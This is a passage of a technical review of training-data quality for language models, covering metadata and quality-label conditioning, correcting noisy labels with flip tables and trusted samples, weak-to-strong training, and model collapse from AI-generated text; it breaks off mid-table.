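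In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues tagged documents with their web addresses, which most web corpora already include. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the name of its site, such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 after the same amount of data and reached 56.7 after 240 billion tokens. On TruthfulQA, the one of the ten that tests common misconceptions, the model trained in this way scored 38.5, compared with 35.2 for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model reached 37.8 after 240 billion tokens, so the improvement may have little to do with telling good sources from bad ones. Each of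 these scores comes from a single training run.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's name with a random string, using the same string for every document from that site, and the average was again 56.7. The real names were therefore unnecessary, and it was enough to mark which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn by itself which groups are useful, or may just be better at organising what it learns, but they do not know which.

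Meaningful names do matter when somebody uses the model. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% when a trivia site's address came before the question, and 53.6% with 4chan's address. Invented addresses also helped. Using one made up to suit each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com, raised the model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but an ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8.

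### Scores from a judge model

A site's name is a poor guide if the site has both good and bad pages. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, a project led by the chip company NVIDIA, instead had a language model judge each document separately:

1. The judge reads the document and gives it 1 to 5 points each for writing style, expertise, educational value, facts (how many there are and whether they are accurate) and efficiency.
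2. It adds an overall score from 1 to 5 and a critique of one or two sentences.
3. The developers turn the overall score into a label from "low" to "high", put it in front of the document and train as usual. They can also use the critique itself as the tag.
4. When they use the model, they put a label or a favourable critique in front of the question.

In one experiment, a model with 7.5 billion parameters was trained from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, with labels only on some of the mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training on the same text. Most of the gain was in mathematics and code. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2, but the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

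In other experiments, they continued training an existing model on mathematics or code alone. There, tagging reached the same scores as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the judge's compute.

The benefit was less clear for a larger model that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, because the labels only reduced the damage from further training. The model first scored 92.1 on GSM8K. More training on mathematics lowered this to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them.

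The labels also did not work quite as their names suggest. Cui and colleagues trained another model on the mixed data, this time starting from one already trained on 95 billion tokens, and tested it with each label on the same eight benchmarks.

| Label in front of the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| Low | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 |
| Medium | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 |
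| High | 51.7 |

Ordinary training on the same data also gave an average of 46.8. The main comparison uses 53.1, the average for the label that did best on these same benchmarks. This makes the gain look somewhat larger than a user should expect, although the ordinary model also used whichever label suited it best. Training with critiques instead of labels raised the average to 55.7, after a search through 50 possible critiques.

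### Tagging compared with filtering

Cui and colleagues also tested whether tagging lower-rated documents works better than leaving them out. They trained models on three versions of a mathematics dataset. The first contained only documents rated 5 points, the second added those rated 4, and the third also added those rated 3. The models made one to eight passes over the data. To account for the datasets' different sizes, the researchers compared models at the same total compute.

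The versions with lower-rated documents did better at every level of compute, and their lead grew as compute increased. The model trained only on top-rated documents got worse after about $10^{21}$ FLOP, probably because it had trained on the same text too many times. This fits the argument for not filtering, which also depends on having enough compute to exhaust the good text.

However, every document in all three versions had a label, so we can't tell how much the labels contributed. The lower-rated documents might have helped just as much without labels, by providing more text. Testing this would require training on the same documents without labels. All three versions also left out documents with 1 or 2 points, so the experiment does not show that the worst text is worth keeping.

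Gao and colleagues also compared tagging with filtering. They trained an ordinary model on the best 70% of a corpus, as selected by a quality classifier. It averaged 56.0, compared with 56.7 for their tagged model. The same classifier had already filtered that corpus once, so a second pass could improve it only a little. Developers can also remove obvious junk and tag the rest.

### Wrong tags

The effect of wrong tags depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. In the example at the start of this section, mixing some ordinary pages into the reliable group lowered the probability of a correct statement from 95% to 81%. That is still much better than 51%. In general, if a share $w$ of the "reliable" tags are wrong and the mistakes have nothing to do with what the pages say, the probability is

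$$0.95 - 0.55\,w.$$

This only falls back to 51% when 80% of the tags are wrong, which is what one would get by tagging pages at random.

The labels are worse if the judge makes the same mistakes as the corpus. Language models used as judges are also trained on web text, so a judge may rate pages that repeat the equal-transit story as accurate. Suppose it labels 60% of the equal-transit pages and 40% of the correct ones "high". In the invented corpus of 70 wrong pages and 30 correct ones, 42 wrong pages and 12 correct ones would get that label. A model asked for "high" text would then give the wrong explanation 78% of the time, compared with 70% without a tag.

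Some of the judge's published ratings suggest that this could happen. One document in the mathematics dataset is an answer to a missing question. It contains a guess that the problem is "likely the fraction" with some unknown denominator, and the conclusion that the result depends on the denominator. The judge gave it 5 points for facts and 4 overall. Another document correctly explains the difference between a statement and its converse, using Los Angeles and California as an example. The judge gave it 3 points for facts, because they were accurate but too well known, and 3 overall. By this standard, a plain and correct page about lift could easily get a lower score than a detailed wrong one.

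A tag can also change the model's output in unwanted ways. When Cui and colleagues asked their model for "high" code, its score on a programming test called MBPP fell from 49.6 to 21.8, because the model gave its functions longer, more descriptive names and the test only accepted the expected ones. After they added the expected function name to each question, "high" scored 59.4, against 52.1 without a label, but "low" scored even higher, at 61.5. They think the judge's criteria, which they wrote for general text, favor conventional code more than good code.

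Source tags avoid the need for a judge, but somebody still has to know which source to ask for. For questions about lift, a developer could ask for text from NASA's site, but most other subjects have no obvious site to ask for. A tag such as "textbook" would not help much with lift, since some textbooks also contain the false equal-transit explanation.

### Questions without a tag

People who use a model rarely know what tags it learned from. Without a tag, the model has to infer the likely source from the question $x$, and the probability of an answer $y$ becomes

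$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\text{tag}} p(\text{tag} \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, \text{tag}).$$

If the question resembles a homework post, the model will lean towards the answers found on homework sites.

Training with tags can make this inference worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on sequences of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five choices between two sets of rules determined each sequence's grammar, and the tags revealed none, one, three or all five. They hid the tag in half of the training sequences. After training, they gave the models the beginning of an untagged sequence and checked how often the models completed it grammatically.

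| Choices revealed by the tag in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

With detailed tags, the models did very badly on the shortest prompts, but about as well as the untagged model or slightly better on longer ones. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the two factors in the formula: tags make it easier to learn what each source's text is like, but give the model less practice at working out the source without them. One result that supports this is that simple classifiers could not identify the grammar from these models' activations after five tokens, but could after 50 or 100. The explanation may be incomplete, because all the models were about equally good at predicting the next token, even at the sixth position.

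It is easier to identify a text's source from ordinary words than from symbols in an artificial grammar, so real models may need less text to recover. The benchmark averages reported by Gao and colleagues can't show whether they do, because each prompt included five worked examples before the question. With prompts that long, a weakness on short questions would not show up.

A company that runs its own chatbot can solve the problem by adding the tag to every request automatically, but it can't do this for a model that other people download and run themselves, so that model has to work without tags. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on tagged text didn't work without them, averaging 50.3. They fixed this with a final stage of training on untagged text.

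But a final stage that uses the same mixture of documents also teaches the model to base its answers to untagged questions on that mixture. In the example at the start of this section, the probability of a correct statement would go back to 51%. A developer who wants good answers without a tag should therefore use mostly reliable documents in the final stage. If reliable documents made up 90% of that stage instead of 20%, and the model adapted fully, the probability would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 ≈ 90%. This requires a much smaller amount of reliable text than training only on reliable documents from the start, since the final stage is a tenth of the training.

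## Learning from wrong labels with a trusted sample

Some training data consist of questions with recorded answers, such as photographs with labels or chatbot replies that people have rated. Developers can correct wrong answers in such data statistically without deleting any examples. They must either know how the errors arise or have a small set of examples whose answers they trust.

### The flip table

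Suppose raters mark chatbot replies as good or bad. They reject 20% of the good replies and approve 40% of the bad ones. A flip table lists the chance that each true label turns into another one in the records:

| True label | Raters record "good" | Raters record "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 20% |
| Bad | 40% | 60% |

Suppose 30% of the replies in a group of similar replies are actually good. If raters approve 80% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, they approve 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 52% of the group. Most of the labels are then "good" even though most of the replies are bad. A model trained on these labels learns that such replies are usually good, and more ratings of this kind only make it more confident.

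A developer who knows the two error rates can work backwards. Write $\rho_+$ for the error rate on good replies and $\rho_-$ for the error rate on bad ones. Then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{recorded share} - \rho_-}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-} = \frac{0.52 - 0.40}{1 - 0.20 - 0.40} = 0.30.$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues use this relation in *Learning with Noisy Labels* to show when the majority label is wrong. With these error rates, raters approve more than half of any group in which over 25% of the replies are good, so the majority label is wrong for every group in which between 25% and 50% are good. The developer can fix this by raising the cut-off for counting a group as good from 50% approval to 60%. When the two error rates are equal and below one half, the right cut-off stays at 50%, so the majority label is still correct.

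The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 ratings, the recorded share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.4 raises this to 12.5. If raters rejected 60% of good replies and approved 40% of bad ones, they would approve 40% of replies regardless of how many were good. The denominator would then be zero, and the true share couldn't be estimated from any number of ratings.

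### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to estimate the rates is to have an expert check some examples. If the expert identifies 200 good replies and the raters rejected 40 of them, the estimate of $\rho_+$ is 20%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The expert needs to check bad replies in the same way to estimate the other rate.

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) estimate the flip table without checking any labels. They train an ordinary network on the recorded labels, find the image it rates most likely to be labelled "cat", and assume that this image really is a cat. If the network gives it an 80% chance of the label "cat" and a 20% chance of "dog", those numbers become the table's row for cats.

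Natarajan and colleagues instead try different rates and keep those that work best on held-out data. The held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors, so good results on them are weaker evidence than an expert's check.

Misjudging the rates can reverse the conclusion. In the example, the recorded share is 52% and the true share is 30%, but a developer who assumes the wrong rates would calculate something else:

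| Assumed error rate on good replies | Assumed error rate on bad replies | Calculated share of good replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 44% |
| 30% | 30% | 55% |
| 40% | 20% | 80% |

Natarajan and colleagues deliberately gave their method wrong rates on six small datasets and found it fairly robust. However, the two true rates were equal in these tests. Misjudging both by the same amount in the same direction leaves the cut-off at 50%, so the tests may be weak evidence of robustness to mistakes that affect one label more than the other.

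### Building the table into training

Loss correction uses the flip table during training, so the developer doesn't have to sort examples into groups first. In the version by Natarajan and colleagues, each recorded label counts partly against itself. Let $\ell_+$ be the loss if the true label is "good" and $\ell_-$ the loss if it is "bad". With the error rates above, the corrected losses are

- $1.5\,\ell_+ - 0.5\,\ell_-$ for a reply that raters recorded as good
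- $2\,\ell_- - \ell_+$ for a reply that raters recorded as bad.

For a reply that is actually good, the average is 0.8 × (1.5ℓ₊ − 0.5ℓ₋) + 0.2 × (2ℓ₋ − ℓ₊) = ℓ₊, which is the model's loss on the correct label. For a bad reply, the average is likewise ℓ₋.

Patrini and colleagues extended this to any number of classes and also tested a simpler version, called forward correction. The network predicts the true label, and the developers multiply its prediction by the flip table before comparing it with the recorded label. If the network gives a reply a 30% chance of being good, multiplying by the table gives a 52% chance that raters approved it. The network can then fit the ratings without learning to repeat the raters' mistakes.

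The test of forward correction used images, and 60% of the labels in some classes were changed to a particular similar class. The accuracies below are on correctly labelled test images.

| Images | Trained on original labels | Flipped labels, no correction | Correction with the true table | Correction with an estimated table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
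| Photographs, 10 classes | 90.1% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true table, the networks recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, even though most labels in the affected classes were wrong. This is consistent with the one-half limit, because the table is information from outside the data.

The estimated table failed on the 100-class photographs, probably because the method chose the wrong examples to represent each class. In that test, 60% of each animal's images had the next animal's label, so 60% of beavers had the label "dolphin" but only 40% of dolphins did. The image most likely to have the label "dolphin" was therefore a beaver. When only 20% of labels were flipped, the estimated table gave 64.2% accuracy, compared with 63.5% without correction and 68.1% with the true table. Each result for photographs comes from a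 single training run.

Errors in real labels are harder to correct than errors added artificially. Patrini and colleagues also used a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels and 50,000 with checked ones. They compared the two kinds of label to estimate the flip table, which lists how often each class is mislabeled as each other class.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A million unreliable labels, no correction | 68.9% |
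| A million unreliable labels, forward correction | 69.8% |
| 50,000 checked labels only | 75.2% |
| Forward correction on the million, then fine-tuning on the 50,000 | 80.4% |

The checked labels were therefore much more useful as training examples than for estimating the table. No experiment tried fine-tuning after uncorrected training, so we can't tell how much the correction contributed to the 80.4%.

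One likely reason for the small gain is that a flip table assumes errors depend only on the true label. A person who confuses two kinds of jacket probably does so more often in some photographs than in others. Likewise, a rater who believes the equal-transit story will reject correct explanations of lift but may judge chemistry answers well. A developer could make a separate table for each topic, but would need checked examples for each.

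### What networks learn first

Other methods don't need a flip table. They rely on networks usually learning correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. Photographs of cats have features in common, so their correct labels push the network's parameters in similar directions, while random wrong labels push in many directions and largely cancel out.

Later in training, the balance shifts towards the wrong labels, because an example pushes the network harder the further its label's predicted probability is below 1. A correct label with a probability of 0.99 is only 0.01 short, while a wrong one with a probability of 0.01 is 0.99 short, so the wrong label pushes about 99 times as hard. A network with enough parameters can reduce the remaining loss by memorising individual photographs and their wrong labels, but it may then do worse on new photographs.

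*Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation* (Leeney, Handley and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that use this order. Early-Learning Regularisation adds a term to the loss that discourages the network from memorising noise later in training. Co-teaching and MentorNet select examples that are probably clean. DivideMix uses each example's loss to split the data into probably clean and probably corrupt groups, then continues training with methods that do not need every label.

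These methods all assume that correct labels are easier to learn than wrong ones, which is reasonable when errors are random. If 90 of 100 cat photographs have the label "cat" and the other ten have ten different labels, a network that has learned these frequencies has a loss of about 0.11 on each correct label and 4.6 on each wrong one.

In the invented corpus about lift, the same rule of keeping only low-loss pages would discard all the correct ones. A model that has learned the frequencies has a loss of 0.36 on each of the 70 equal-transit pages and 1.20 on each of the 30 correct pages.

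### A probability that each label is corrupt

Leeney and colleagues use a method that describes the errors explicitly. They developed it from earlier work on removing radio interference from astronomical data. Their network has three outputs for each input $x$: its prediction $p(y|x)$ of the true label, the probability $\pi(x)$ that the label is corrupt, and a prediction $q(y|x)$ of what a corrupt label would be. The probability of the recorded label is

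$$P(y|x) = (1-\pi(x))\,p(y|x) + \pi(x)\,q(y|x).$$

Training raises this probability for all the recorded labels at once. Afterwards, the probability that a particular label is corrupt is

$$\frac{\pi(x)\,q(y|x)}{(1-\pi(x))\,p(y|x) + \pi(x)\,q(y|x)}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog". The network gives this label a probability of 0.02 if the label is clean and 0.9 if it is corrupt, and 10% of such photographs have corrupt labels. The probability that the label is corrupt is then 0.09 / (0.018 + 0.09) ≈ 83%.

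The network can't treat every difficult example as corrupt, because the probabilities in $q$ have to add up to one. An error process that could produce any label therefore gives little probability to each. If $q$ spread its probability evenly over ten classes, the same label would have only a 36% probability of being corrupt.

They tested this on photographs in ten classes, with two kinds of label error. In one, they replaced 60% of all labels with random ones, which made 54% of the labels wrong because some replacements happened to be correct. In the other, they changed 60% of the labels in four of the classes to a particular similar class, such as cat to dog, which made only about 24% of all labels wrong. Ordinary training reached 81.2% accuracy with the random errors and 63.6% with the similar-class errors. The similar-class errors were less frequent but did much more damage because they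 followed a pattern.

The method helped most at moderate rates of directed error. With 40% of the labels changed in the four classes, it reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for ordinary training and 80.2% for the best of the other robust losses. With 60% changed, it reached 64.2%, hardly better than ordinary training. At that rate, the wrong label was more common than the correct one in the affected classes, and the method treated some corrupt labels as clean.

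These results have some limits. Even at 40%, the network did not learn that truck labels were often corrupt. The experiments also used image features from a network already trained on another dataset, and did not include loss correction or methods that select examples.

A more basic problem is that the formula for $P(y|x)$ gives the same value if $p$ and $q$ swap places and $\pi$ becomes $1-\pi$. The labels alone can't determine which prediction is the clean one, so the method depends on how training starts and on correct labels being easier to learn.

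Other methods make assumptions about where bad data lie. *Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) removes a chosen share of the data so that the rest differs as much as possible from the full dataset. Its guarantee assumes that bad points are either far from the clean ones or so close to them that they are locally indistinguishable. A page that gives the equal-transit explanation of lift may look much like a correct page but contain a very different answer, so this assumption doesn't fit it well.

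### How much a trusted sample is worth

Even a few trusted examples can be worth more than a large amount of polluted data. In the estimation problem studied by Chaudhuri and colleagues, the squared error from $k$ trusted samples is about $1/k$, and the error from unlimited data with a corruption rate of λ is about $\lambda^2$. Ignoring constant factors, the trusted samples alone are better when

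$$k > \frac{1}{\lambda^2}.$$

A dozen trusted samples are enough at a corruption rate of 30%, but more than 10,000 are needed at 1%. These figures are for the worst case when estimating one average, and a language model has to learn far more than that.

A trusted sample can also make a mostly corrupt dataset usable, as *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows. When at most half the data are genuine, list-decodable learning can give only a short list of candidates. In the paper's semi-verified model, the algorithm also gets a few data points that are certain to be genuine and can use them to choose from the list.

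Suppose 250 of 1,000 measurements are genuine and centred on 5, and an attacker has made three equally convincing groups centred on 0, 10 and 20. Without further information, the best an algorithm can do is list all four centres. If genuine measurements usually fall within 1 of their centre, a single trusted measurement of 5.6 is enough to choose 5 from the list.

A trusted sample can be large enough to choose between candidates even when it is too small to learn from directly. In 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average of 20 trusted points is typically about 7 units from the true mean. But to choose between two candidate means, we only need to know where their average lies along the line between the candidates. The standard error in that direction is about 0.22, so 20 points can easily distinguish candidates that are 2 units apart.

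The trusted points can only be used to select a candidate from the list, so the result is no better than the best candidate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, which limited the accuracy possible with trusted data.

A developer with several candidate models can use the same idea. If two models disagree on 5% of questions, an expert who checks 100 random questions will see only about five that distinguish them. Checking questions on which the models disagree would be better.

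### Correcting a pool with a random audit

Gligić and Farahi's method uses trusted examples to correct an automatic judge's errors. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 images for whether they come from the intended source, and the scores add up to 6,000. An expert checks 1,000 of the images, chosen at random. The classifier's scores for these add up to 600, but only 400 come from the intended source, so the classifier overcounted by 200 in a tenth of the pool. The corrected total is 6,000 − 10 × 200 = 4,000.

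They apply this correction to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two samples differ. Let $S_{pp}$ be the average similarity between two items from a clean distribution $p$, $S_{qq}$ the average between two items from the genuine part $q$ of the pool, and $S_{pq}$ the average between one item from each. The measure is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_{pp} + S_{qq} - 2S_{pq}.$$

The measured difference between two distributions is zero when they are the same and, for suitable ways of measuring similarity, only then. Developers can train a model by comparing its output with the genuine part of the pool and adjusting the model to reduce this difference.

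The scores don't have to be accurate, but the audit has to be random and free of mistakes. In one test, Gligić and Farahi fitted a line to data with clusters of outliers, using automatic scores that were only slightly better than chance. The true slope was 2. Ordinary least squares gave an average of 0.92, and the corrected method gave 2.00. The corrected method's average error in the line's two parameters was 35% lower than the error from using the audited points alone.

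In another test, the polluted samples did not look unusual. The task was to predict the strength of concrete after 28 days, but some training samples had cured for a week or less, and the data did not include curing time. With half the samples polluted, the new method's error was 34% lower than that of the next-best method trained on the whole pool. This comparison excludes models trained only on the audited samples.

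Discarding the unaudited data can be better when the pollution rate is high. In a test on generating handwritten digits, the corrected method beat training on audited images alone at pollution rates up to 50%, but not consistently above that. Gligić and Farahi have not tested the method systematically on high-dimensional data. Its exact form compares every pair of items, which would be impractical for a web corpus.

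### Letting trusted examples set the weights

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use trusted examples to decide how much each training example should count:

1. Give every training example a weight of 1 and train a model.
2. Measure its loss on a small trusted set from the intended subject.
3. Calculate how that loss would change if each training example had counted slightly more.
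4. Raise the weights of examples that would reduce the loss, lower the others, and train again.

They tested this on reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The training data were about 155,000 comparisons by members of the public, and the trusted set had 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Ordinary training gave a loss of 0.663 on separate test comparisons in those subjects, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557.

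Adding 110,000 comparisons labelled by an AI model to 45,000 human-labelled ones made the reward model worse without the weights but better with them. In other tests, the method almost always recovered the performance lost to comparisons from suspected bots.

Trusted examples can also go directly into the training data. Driss and colleagues compared several ways of dividing these examples and got the best results by using 250 to set the weights and training on the others. This suggests that developers need few examples to identify useful data, at least for a single subject. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also helped models with up to 7 billion, so developers may not have to repeat this compute-intensive step for a large model.

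Driss and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which this works better than ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the trusted set. Half of the inputs have correct labels and half have slightly wrong ones. Training on everything makes the model rely on an irrelevant feature. The trusted set is too small for fine-tuning to undo this, but large enough to identify a subset of the training data with correct labels.

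The example assumes a linear model, a procedure that always finds the best subset, and a pool with enough correct labels. For lift, the method could give more weight to the 30 correct pages, but if every page gave the equal-transit story, no choice of weights would help. Errors in the trusted set would also affect the weights. If the people who checked it believed in equal transit, the method would favour the wrong pages.

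### Strong students and weak teachers

Sometimes nobody can check the answers reliably, and the only available labels come from a weaker model or from people who know less than the model does. The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, described earlier, imitated this by training strong models on the labels of weaker ones. Researchers often report how much of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels it recovers:

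$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

Suppose the teacher answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Half of its errors are random, and the other half follow a pattern the student can learn. A student that ignores the random errors but copies the patterned ones is right 90% of the time. If training on correct labels would have given 100%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and 100%. The student's accuracy alone doesn't show that it learned all its remaining errors from the teacher.

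*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. The result is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the truth is among the functions that the student can represent, and that averaging any two of these functions gives another one. If training finds the function closest to the teacher's labels, then

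$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement}.$$

If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. But if the student can represent the teacher's answers exactly, the closest function is the teacher's own, and the disagreement is zero. The student is then only guaranteed to do no worse than the teacher. This is the situation in Christiano's argument, where the model predicts people well enough to reproduce their mistakes.

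The paper also warns against training the student for too long, because the student then starts to fit the teacher's errors. The other main condition is that the teacher must already be fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

Developers can detect when the student starts copying errors from the weak labels by testing it on a trusted sample during training. Its accuracy on the weak labels isn't a useful warning, because it keeps rising even as the student copies the errors. With 100 trusted questions and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so developers would notice a large drop but could easily miss a small one. If experts can check only the easier questions, the student may also start copying errors on the harder ones without any drop in its score.

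## Text written by AI models in the training data

A model trained on recent web pages learns partly from text that earlier models wrote, much like a strong model trained on a weaker model's outputs. But nobody selected these earlier models to train on, and their text is seldom labeled with the model that wrote it. The best-known danger is model collapse, the gradual loss of rare cases and variety in what models write.

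### A shrinking bell curve

Suppose we draw 100 points from a bell curve with a variance of 1. We fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make these points most probable. Then we draw 100 new points from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat.

The fitted variance is the points' average squared distance from their own mean. Points always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance falls by a factor of 99/100 each time. After $t$ generations it is

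$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t,$$

which is about 0.37 after 100 generations. About one point in 370 from the original curve lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. On a curve with the same centre and a variance of 0.37, fewer than one in a million do.

Multiplying each estimate by 100/99 removes the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays at 1, but only because a few runs with very large variances raise the average. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 0.36 after 100 generations. The centre also drifts, and after 100 generations its expected squared distance from the true centre equals the original variance.

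The same thing happens to competing claims. If each generation copies 100 pages at random from the one before, only one claim eventually remains, and each claim's chance of being that one equals its original share. The correct account of lift, with 30 pages in 100, would disappear 70% of the time. For common claims this is slow, and would take about 120 generations on average with 100 pages and over a million with a million pages. But a claim on a single page has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

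### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, gave it each block of 64 tokens from the training set, and had it write the next 64. This produced a dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated the process for nine generations.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports a language model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data was mixed in at each generation, performance got only slightly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation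 model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Some features of the design probably made collapse faster than it would be on the web. Each new dataset replaced most or all of the old one, and the models wrote their text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. However, the prompts always came from real articles, which would have slowed collapse.

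In *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*, Shumailov told Science News that model collapse was unlikely to affect people who use commercial chatbots, because companies check for changes in their data. He thought individuals who build smaller models were at greater risk.

### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained only on the newest model-written text with models trained on that text plus all the earlier data. The researchers first trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the next models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories as well, later models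 did as well as the first or slightly better.

They explain the difference with linear regression, where each model learns from answers that earlier models generated with some random noise. After $n$ generations, the error as a multiple of the first model's error is

$$n \ \text{ if data are replaced}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64 \ \text{ if they accumulate}.$$

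The noise added in generation $i$ affects only a share $1/i$ of the accumulated data, and squaring that share gives $1/i^2$. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation, although by then only 1% of the data are original. If each generation instead gets a dataset as large as the accumulated one but written entirely by its predecessor, the error still grows without limit, reaching about 5.2 times the first model's after 100 generations, so having more data doesn't by itself explain the benefit of accumulation.

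A model can lose rare cases even when its error stays bounded. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

### A small share with a lasting bias

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier result: even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also use linear regression, but there is no loop. A model learns once from a mixture in which a share $p$ of the examples come from a synthetic source. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, its error on real data is about

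$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

where $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the synthetic source's answers and the real ones, leaving out noise. As with the limit from robust statistics, more data shrinks the first term but not the second.

The floor can be very low. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds only 0.0001 to the error, and sampling error doesn't fall to that level until there are 10,000 examples per dimension. A share of 10% adds 0.01, which sampling error reaches at 100 examples per dimension.

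Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original stories and stories written by another GPT-2 model. Including the GPT-2 stories made the models improve more slowly as the amount of training data grew. The researchers expect the curves to level off eventually, so this is weaker evidence than the regression results. A larger model, rather than people, had also generated the original stories.

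### Fresh human text

People still add new text to the web, which most of these experiments leave out. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) assume that each round adds a fixed share α of fresh real data, with the rest coming from the latest model, and that developers keep everything from earlier rounds. If a model trained on $n$ clean examples has an error of order $n^{-b}$, then after $t$ rounds the error is at most of order

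$$t^{-\min(b,\,\alpha)},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $b = \alpha$. The error therefore goes to zero for any positive α, but the guarantee can be very slow. If $b$ is 0.5 and half the new data are real, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. If only 10% are real, it takes about 1,000 times as many.

Their language experiment gave better results than this bound might suggest. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% real text, the output stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting held-out articles. The experiment is important evidence because the theory doesn't directly cover training with cross-entropy loss.

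Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study developers who train only on the latest mixture. If each training set has the same large size, the error settles at

$$\frac{\text{first model's error}}{1-(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

The error is 1.33 times the first model's when half the data are real, and 5.3 times when 10% are. If the training sets keep growing, the error goes to zero. Keeping old data without adding fresh human text can prevent collapse but can't improve on the first model.

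Their formulas imply that filtering out AI text can increase a model's error if the removed text isn't replaced. For example, if half the training text is human-written and a detector removes 70% of the AI text and 5% of the human text, the human share rises from 50% to 76%, but only 62.5% of the data remains. The error then settles at about 1.7 times the first model's, compared with 1.33 times without a filter. If the developer collects enough new text to replace what the filter removed, the figure falls to 1.06. The calculation assumes that AI text contains only sampling errors, and a filter is more useful if the text has a lasting bias.

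### What separates the results

Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

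The rest comes from different assumptions.

| Study | Earlier data | Fresh real data | Errors in the AI text | Result |
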